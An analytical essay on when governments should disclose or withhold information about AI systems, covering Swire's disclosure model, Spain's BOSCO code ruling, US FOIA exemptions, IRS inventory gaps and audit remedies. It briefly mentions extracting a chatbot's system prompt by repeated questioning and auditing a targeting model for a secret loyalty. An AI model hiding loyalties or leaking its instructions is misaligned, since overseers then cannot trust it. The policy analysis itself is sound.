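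If the benefits chatbot's prompt contained the password to the claims database, publishing the prompt would expose the database. But the agency's mistake would be putting the password there, and it could publish the rest of the prompt once it moved the password. It would be a similar mistake to rely on an instruction such as "never reveal a claimant's address" to protect the records, because a language model usually follows its instructions but sometimes fails to. The agency should set up the database to refuse any request for a claimant's record unless that claimant has logged in.

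The threshold of the hypothetical fraud-risk model is harder to classify. Like a password, it is short and the agency can change it. But the threshold determines whose payment an officer may hold, so claimants have a legitimate interest in it that they do not have in someone else's password, which only controls access.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Many computer security experts say that there is "no security through obscurity", while military planners have long treated secrecy as essential. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, an American law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to explain when each side is right. He asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Rating each effect as low or high gives four cases.

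| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Disclosure improves security in the open-source case and damages it in the military case. In the information-sharing case it involves a trade-off, because it helps both attackers and defenders. In the public-domain case the facts are already easy to find, so publishing them again makes little difference.

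To explain what helps attackers, Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft of the theory, used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in. If he survives, he will walk around the pit next time and can tell his friends where it is. The value of secrecy therefore depends on several factors:

- How well the hidden defence works against someone who does not know about it.
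- How many times attackers can try. A secret that stops one attack may be useless against thousands of cheap attempts.
- How much they learn from each attempt. A pit is visible after someone falls in, but a burglar can pass a hidden camera without ever noticing it.
- How easily they can tell one another what they have learned.
- How often the defender changes the defence. If the owner keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones, last week's map is worthless.

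Disclosure helps defenders when outsiders know enough to find flaws, when publicity pushes the owner to repair them, or when other people run the same system and need the repair too. An army gains less from openness because it can identify its own defenders and order them to fix a problem, whereas the maker of popular software often cannot warn every user about a flaw without also telling attackers.

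The model organises the question but doesn't give precise answers. In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security specialist Shostack observed that it ranks its factors as high or low, without numbers. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply from Princeton, drew a simpler test from Swire's argument, based on how hard it is for an attacker to probe the system. If probing is easy, secrecy does little good.

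### Four documents under the model

The table applies Swire's factors to four documents that the invented benefits agency might have.

| | Register entry | Chatbot's system prompt | List of unrepaired weaknesses | Fraud-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can attackers find it out? | Mostly from other public sources | By questioning the chatbot | By testing the system for flaws | By filing claims |
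| How much does one attempt teach them? | Not applicable | Often a lot | Little, unless they find a flaw | A little |
| Can the agency change it quickly? | Not applicable | Yes, the same day | Only when a repair exists | Yes, at some cost in fairness |
| Does publishing it help defenders? | A little | Yes, outsiders can report gaps | Yes, if they can act on it | A little |
| Closest case | Public domain | Open source | Information sharing | Military secrecy |

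Security is rarely a good reason to withhold a whole register entry. The case for publishing a public chatbot's system prompt is also fairly strong, because a determined attacker might extract the prompt anyway through repeated questioning. If only officials can use the chatbot, withholding the prompt may keep it secret, because outsiders cannot question the chatbot.

A list of unrepaired weaknesses is much more dangerous. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported.

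Yet complete silence about a weakness would leave other defenders exposed. Suppose 40 agencies rent the same model, and each needs 30 days to repair a weakness. If the first agency to find it publishes it immediately, attackers have up to 30 days to use it against all 40. If it tells the other 39 privately and publishes after 30 days, they have time to repair it. This plan fails if an agency leaks the information or attackers have already found the flaw. It also depends on the flaw being repairable. Training a language model to resist one attack may leave it open to similar ones, so some details could remain dangerous to publish long after the first fix.

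Secrecy protects the fraud-risk threshold for a while, but a gang can work it out from which of its claims the agency holds. The agency could respond by moving the threshold. If a gang files ten claims a month and needs 30 to locate the threshold, changing it every two months would keep the gang from finding it. But two honest claimants with the same score could then be treated differently because one applied in March and the other in May.

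Swire's two questions are both about security, so they leave out the claimant's interest in checking a decision about her. In a Spanish case, judges had to weigh that interest against the danger of an attack.

### The BOSCO judgment

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that determines who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters the applicant's details and receives a green or red flag, which it must follow. BOSCO gives no specific reason when it rejects an applicant. Civio, a non-profit that monitors public institutions, asked for the source code in 2018. It said it had found errors, including widows being refused the discount.

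Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the technical specification and the test results but let it withhold the code. Two courts agreed with the council, in 2021 and 2024. The Supreme Court overruled them on 11 September 2025 (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*).

The State based its security argument on two official reports. In the first, the office that ran BOSCO warned that an attacker could study the code to find a flaw unknown to anyone else, and that the ministry would then have no fix ready and might not notice the attack. The office said the attacker could read or alter data about applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence, and might reach other databases. It also raised the possibility that intruders would use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the second report, the National Cryptologic Centre concluded that revealing source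 code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

The judges accepted that disclosure carried some risk, since they could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact. But they objected that if revealing code increases the danger for every application, as the cryptologic centre reasoned, the State could refuse every request for code. Spanish law requires officials to weigh the harm against the public interest in each case, so security is not an absolute limit. That weighing was missing from the 2024 judgment.

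The Supreme Court then weighed the competing interests itself. It found that the State had not described the risks in enough detail and that the system at risk had a narrow function. The code contained no applicants' data. Openness could also improve security, because officials would take more care over a program that outsiders would inspect, and those outsiders might find flaws early. The judges pointed out that Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

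Other considerations favored disclosure. BOSCO decided whether poor households received help, any error in it would affect every similar applicant, and no independent authority supervised such programs. The judges held that a description of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because only the code would show whether it followed the legal rules exactly.

Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) describes the Tribunal Supremo as requiring transparency for any public algorithm that affects people's rights. The judgment is narrower about code. The court said that transparency may sometimes require access to it. It ordered the ministry to give the code to Civio but did not order it to publish the code. In discussing intellectual property, the court also suggested possible conditions for such access, such as a signed promise of limited use or a duty of confidentiality.

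The ruling would not settle a dispute over the hypothetical fraud-risk model. BOSCO translates public legal rules into code, so an applicant who studies it learns mainly what is already in the law. A fraud model relies on patterns that no statute lists, and someone who knew them could avoid detection. The benefits agency would therefore have a stronger case for withholding documents than the Spanish ministry did, but under the BOSCO reasoning it would still have to explain the specific harm disclosure would cause.

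Civio won the case but says it had still not received the code at the end of 2025. It has also counted 1,266 transparency rulings that Spanish authorities did not comply with between 2015 and March 2025.

### Three grounds for withholding

Governments usually justify secrecy by citing national security, law enforcement methods or commercial confidentiality. The US Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for each, but requires agencies to release any part of a record they can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Since 2016, to withhold a record, agencies have generally had to foresee a specific harm to an interest the exemption protects. A requester can sue over a refusal, and the judge can read the disputed record in private.

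Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. A record does not qualify just because it is about a weapon. But judges tend to defer to officials' predictions of harm. *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, an article on secrecy and terrorism, describes a consensus within much of the American government after 2001 that the terrorist threat required less openness.

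Swire's factors support secrecy for many military systems. An enemy may have few chances to test a targeting system before a war, so it cannot learn its weak points by trial and error. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on using such a system. The Pentagon published its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. That requirement does not reveal how any weapon finds its target.

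Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques and procedures, and it protects guidelines if disclosure could reasonably be expected to help people get around the law. Federal courts disagree about whether that condition also applies to techniques and procedures. Law enforcement includes civil work such as tax audits, and a separate tax statute lets the government withhold the standards for choosing which returns to audit if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

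Swire's examples of the pit and the camera help show when security is a convincing ground for withholding documents. If the fraud-risk model stops a payment, the claimant learns that something in her claim raised suspicion, and a gang can learn from this too. If an investigator quietly checks bank records instead, claimants learn almost nothing, and the method can stay secret for years. But honest people may then never find out that the agency wrongly investigated them. Swire took a similar view of Carnivore, the FBI's system for monitoring email. He thought that better security alone probably could not justify opening it to inspection, but that other reasons might.

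Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, protects the vendor rather than the public. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected many courts' requirement that the government show substantial competitive harm. The government can now withhold commercial information that the vendor customarily keeps private, at least where it has promised the vendor privacy.

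Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman documented the effects of such claims before that ruling. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), they sent 42 records requests about six predictive programs to public bodies in 23 states. The requests relied on state laws, so the results do not directly test the federal exemptions. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm, including the weight of each factor, and substantial detail about its development. Vendors' secrecy claims were one obstacle, but agencies had also not insisted on disclosure in their contracts and had not created useful records, a gap that changing the exemptions would not have filled.

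The Tribunal Supremo gave commercial secrecy little weight in the BOSCO case because the State had created the program for a public purpose and mostly outside any market. A private vendor would have a stronger claim. It may also describe a commercial worry as a security risk, so officials should ask who would misuse the information. A document that would help only the vendor's competitors does not endanger the agency's system. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the security and competitive motives separately.

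### What the tax service leaves out

A public inventory can omit more than half of an agency's AI uses. The US tax service, the IRS, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The IRS had marked 65 of them as either too sensitive to publish or research exempt from publication. The GAO gives one figure for both groups, so readers cannot tell how many uses the IRS considered sensitive. In December 2024, the public inventory listed 49 uses, while the internal list had 107.

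Some tools were missing from the internal list as well. GAO identified several that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. Another tool, which looks for potential insider threats among users of IRS systems, was under way by November 2022 but was not listed until June 2025. Officials attributed some delays to changing requirements and the time needed to explain them to staff. The public cannot tell whether a tool was left off by mistake or withheld deliberately, though only deliberate withholding could protect anyone.

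### Harmless details that combine

Officials sometimes withhold a seemingly harmless detail because an attacker could combine it with others. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the CIA withhold seemingly innocuous facts that might help an observer identify an intelligence source.

Governments can reasonably worry that an attacker will combine several documents to learn something that none of them reveals alone. Suppose an attacker thinks a benefits agency could be running any of 64 combinations of software. A register entry lets her rule out three-quarters of them, leaving 16. A contract notice cuts those to four, and a job advertisement leaves one.

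The documents help an attacker less when she can easily probe the system herself. If the attacker could test each combination in a minute, she could have tried all 64 in about an hour without reading anything. An adversary who has only one chance to attack a military system would gain far more from the same documents.

The theory is also easy to abuse, because officials can claim that almost any fact might be the last missing piece. In a 2005 article, the legal scholar David Pozen warned that such claims are speculative and hard to disprove, and he urged judges to examine them more closely. Judges could, for example, require the agency to explain, in private if necessary, which other facts an attacker would need and what the combination would reveal. The agency should also check whether the disputed detail is already public.

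### Partial remedies and who controls them

Governments can reduce the conflict between secrecy and oversight in four ways: giving reasons for redactions, delaying release, disclosing documents only to a restricted audience, and publishing counts of withheld systems. These remedies are hardest to apply when a system's existence is secret. Suppose a defence ministry has a classified program that picks out possible military vehicles in drone footage and ranks them for an officer to consider as targets. People could die if the program misidentifies an ambulance as an army truck.

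Redaction works best when readers can see what kind of information is missing and why. In Britain the department decides what to redact, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* offers two sample explanations. One is just "EXEMPT: National security", which gives readers little to question. The other is easier to question because it says that details of the datasets could help malicious actors evade the tool and endanger Britain's defences, and it names the section of the law that applies.

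California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a more detailed rule on redaction. It binds companies that develop the most powerful AI models, not the agencies that use them. A developer may redact the safety documents it has to publish where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. No outside body has to approve a redaction, but investigators could later compare the full text with the published version. Requiring agencies to keep the full text too would make it riskier for them to give a false reason for withholding information.

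Neither rule would reveal much about the targeting program. Even a blacked-out page would confirm that the program exists, so the ministry would publish nothing. If it later admitted the program existed, it could redact the technical details and publish the officer's role and the grounds for rejecting a target.

Delayed release suits information that loses its value to attackers. Software researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. An agency could similarly publish a weakness after repairing it, or a fraud threshold after replacing the model. But if the agency alone chooses the date, it can keep postponing. A fixed deadline with a written reason for each extension would make that harder, especially if someone outside the agency had to approve it.

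For the targeting program, the delay could last decades. Under American classification rules, historically valuable records generally become public after 25 years, though some that are still sensitive are exempt. Historians might then learn how often the program had mistaken ambulances for trucks, but too late to protect the people inside them. If the ministry retired the program, it could release the records sooner, unless a successor program used the same methods.

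Restricted disclosure can work while the system is still in use. A statute can give auditors a right to the documents, a judge can order their disclosure in a lawsuit, and legislators can demand them through a committee. At the IRS, for example, GAO auditors examined the internal inventory, including the uses marked as sensitive, and found errors that the public could not have found. They could then publish the numbers without describing every sensitive tool.

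Swire doubted that security clearances were generally suitable for civilian computer systems. The people who could find a flaw in a widely used program, or who need to know about it, are spread across many organisations, and a government cannot clear them all. He also argued that agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no competitors. An agency that could choose its own cleared readers might choose lenient ones.

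This objection is weaker for the targeting program, because the people who must repair it already work for the military or its contractors. Restricted disclosure is therefore the most useful remedy for that program. Auditors with clearance could test the program on footage that was not used to develop it, count its mistakes and inspect the model for a secret loyalty. To run these tests, they would need technical staff and enough computing power as well as permission to read the files.

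Courts would probably do less here. The victims of a mistaken strike might never learn that software had ranked the target, and in the United States the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Legislators can refuse to fund the program even if they cannot discuss it in public. They need the auditors' findings to make that decision, because a ministry briefing would give them only the ministry's own view.

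Publishing aggregate figures would give the public some information when details are withheld. The White House budget office's 2024 memorandum on AI, which M-25-21 later replaced, required agencies to publish such figures for uses they did not list individually. SB 53 includes a similar requirement covering developers. From 2027, a state office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about serious safety incidents.

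A useful count would give a separate number for each reason for withholding, which the IRS figure does not do. Outsiders would also need to check it against contracts and budgets, because a count based on the internal IRS list would have missed the criminal-case tools. Very small numbers could reveal too much, so a ministry might give a range or combine several programs.

Such a count could include the targeting program without revealing to outsiders that it existed. If the defence ministry reported that independent testers had examined 18 of the 30 classified AI systems it used, legislators and reporters could ask why the testers had not examined the other 12.
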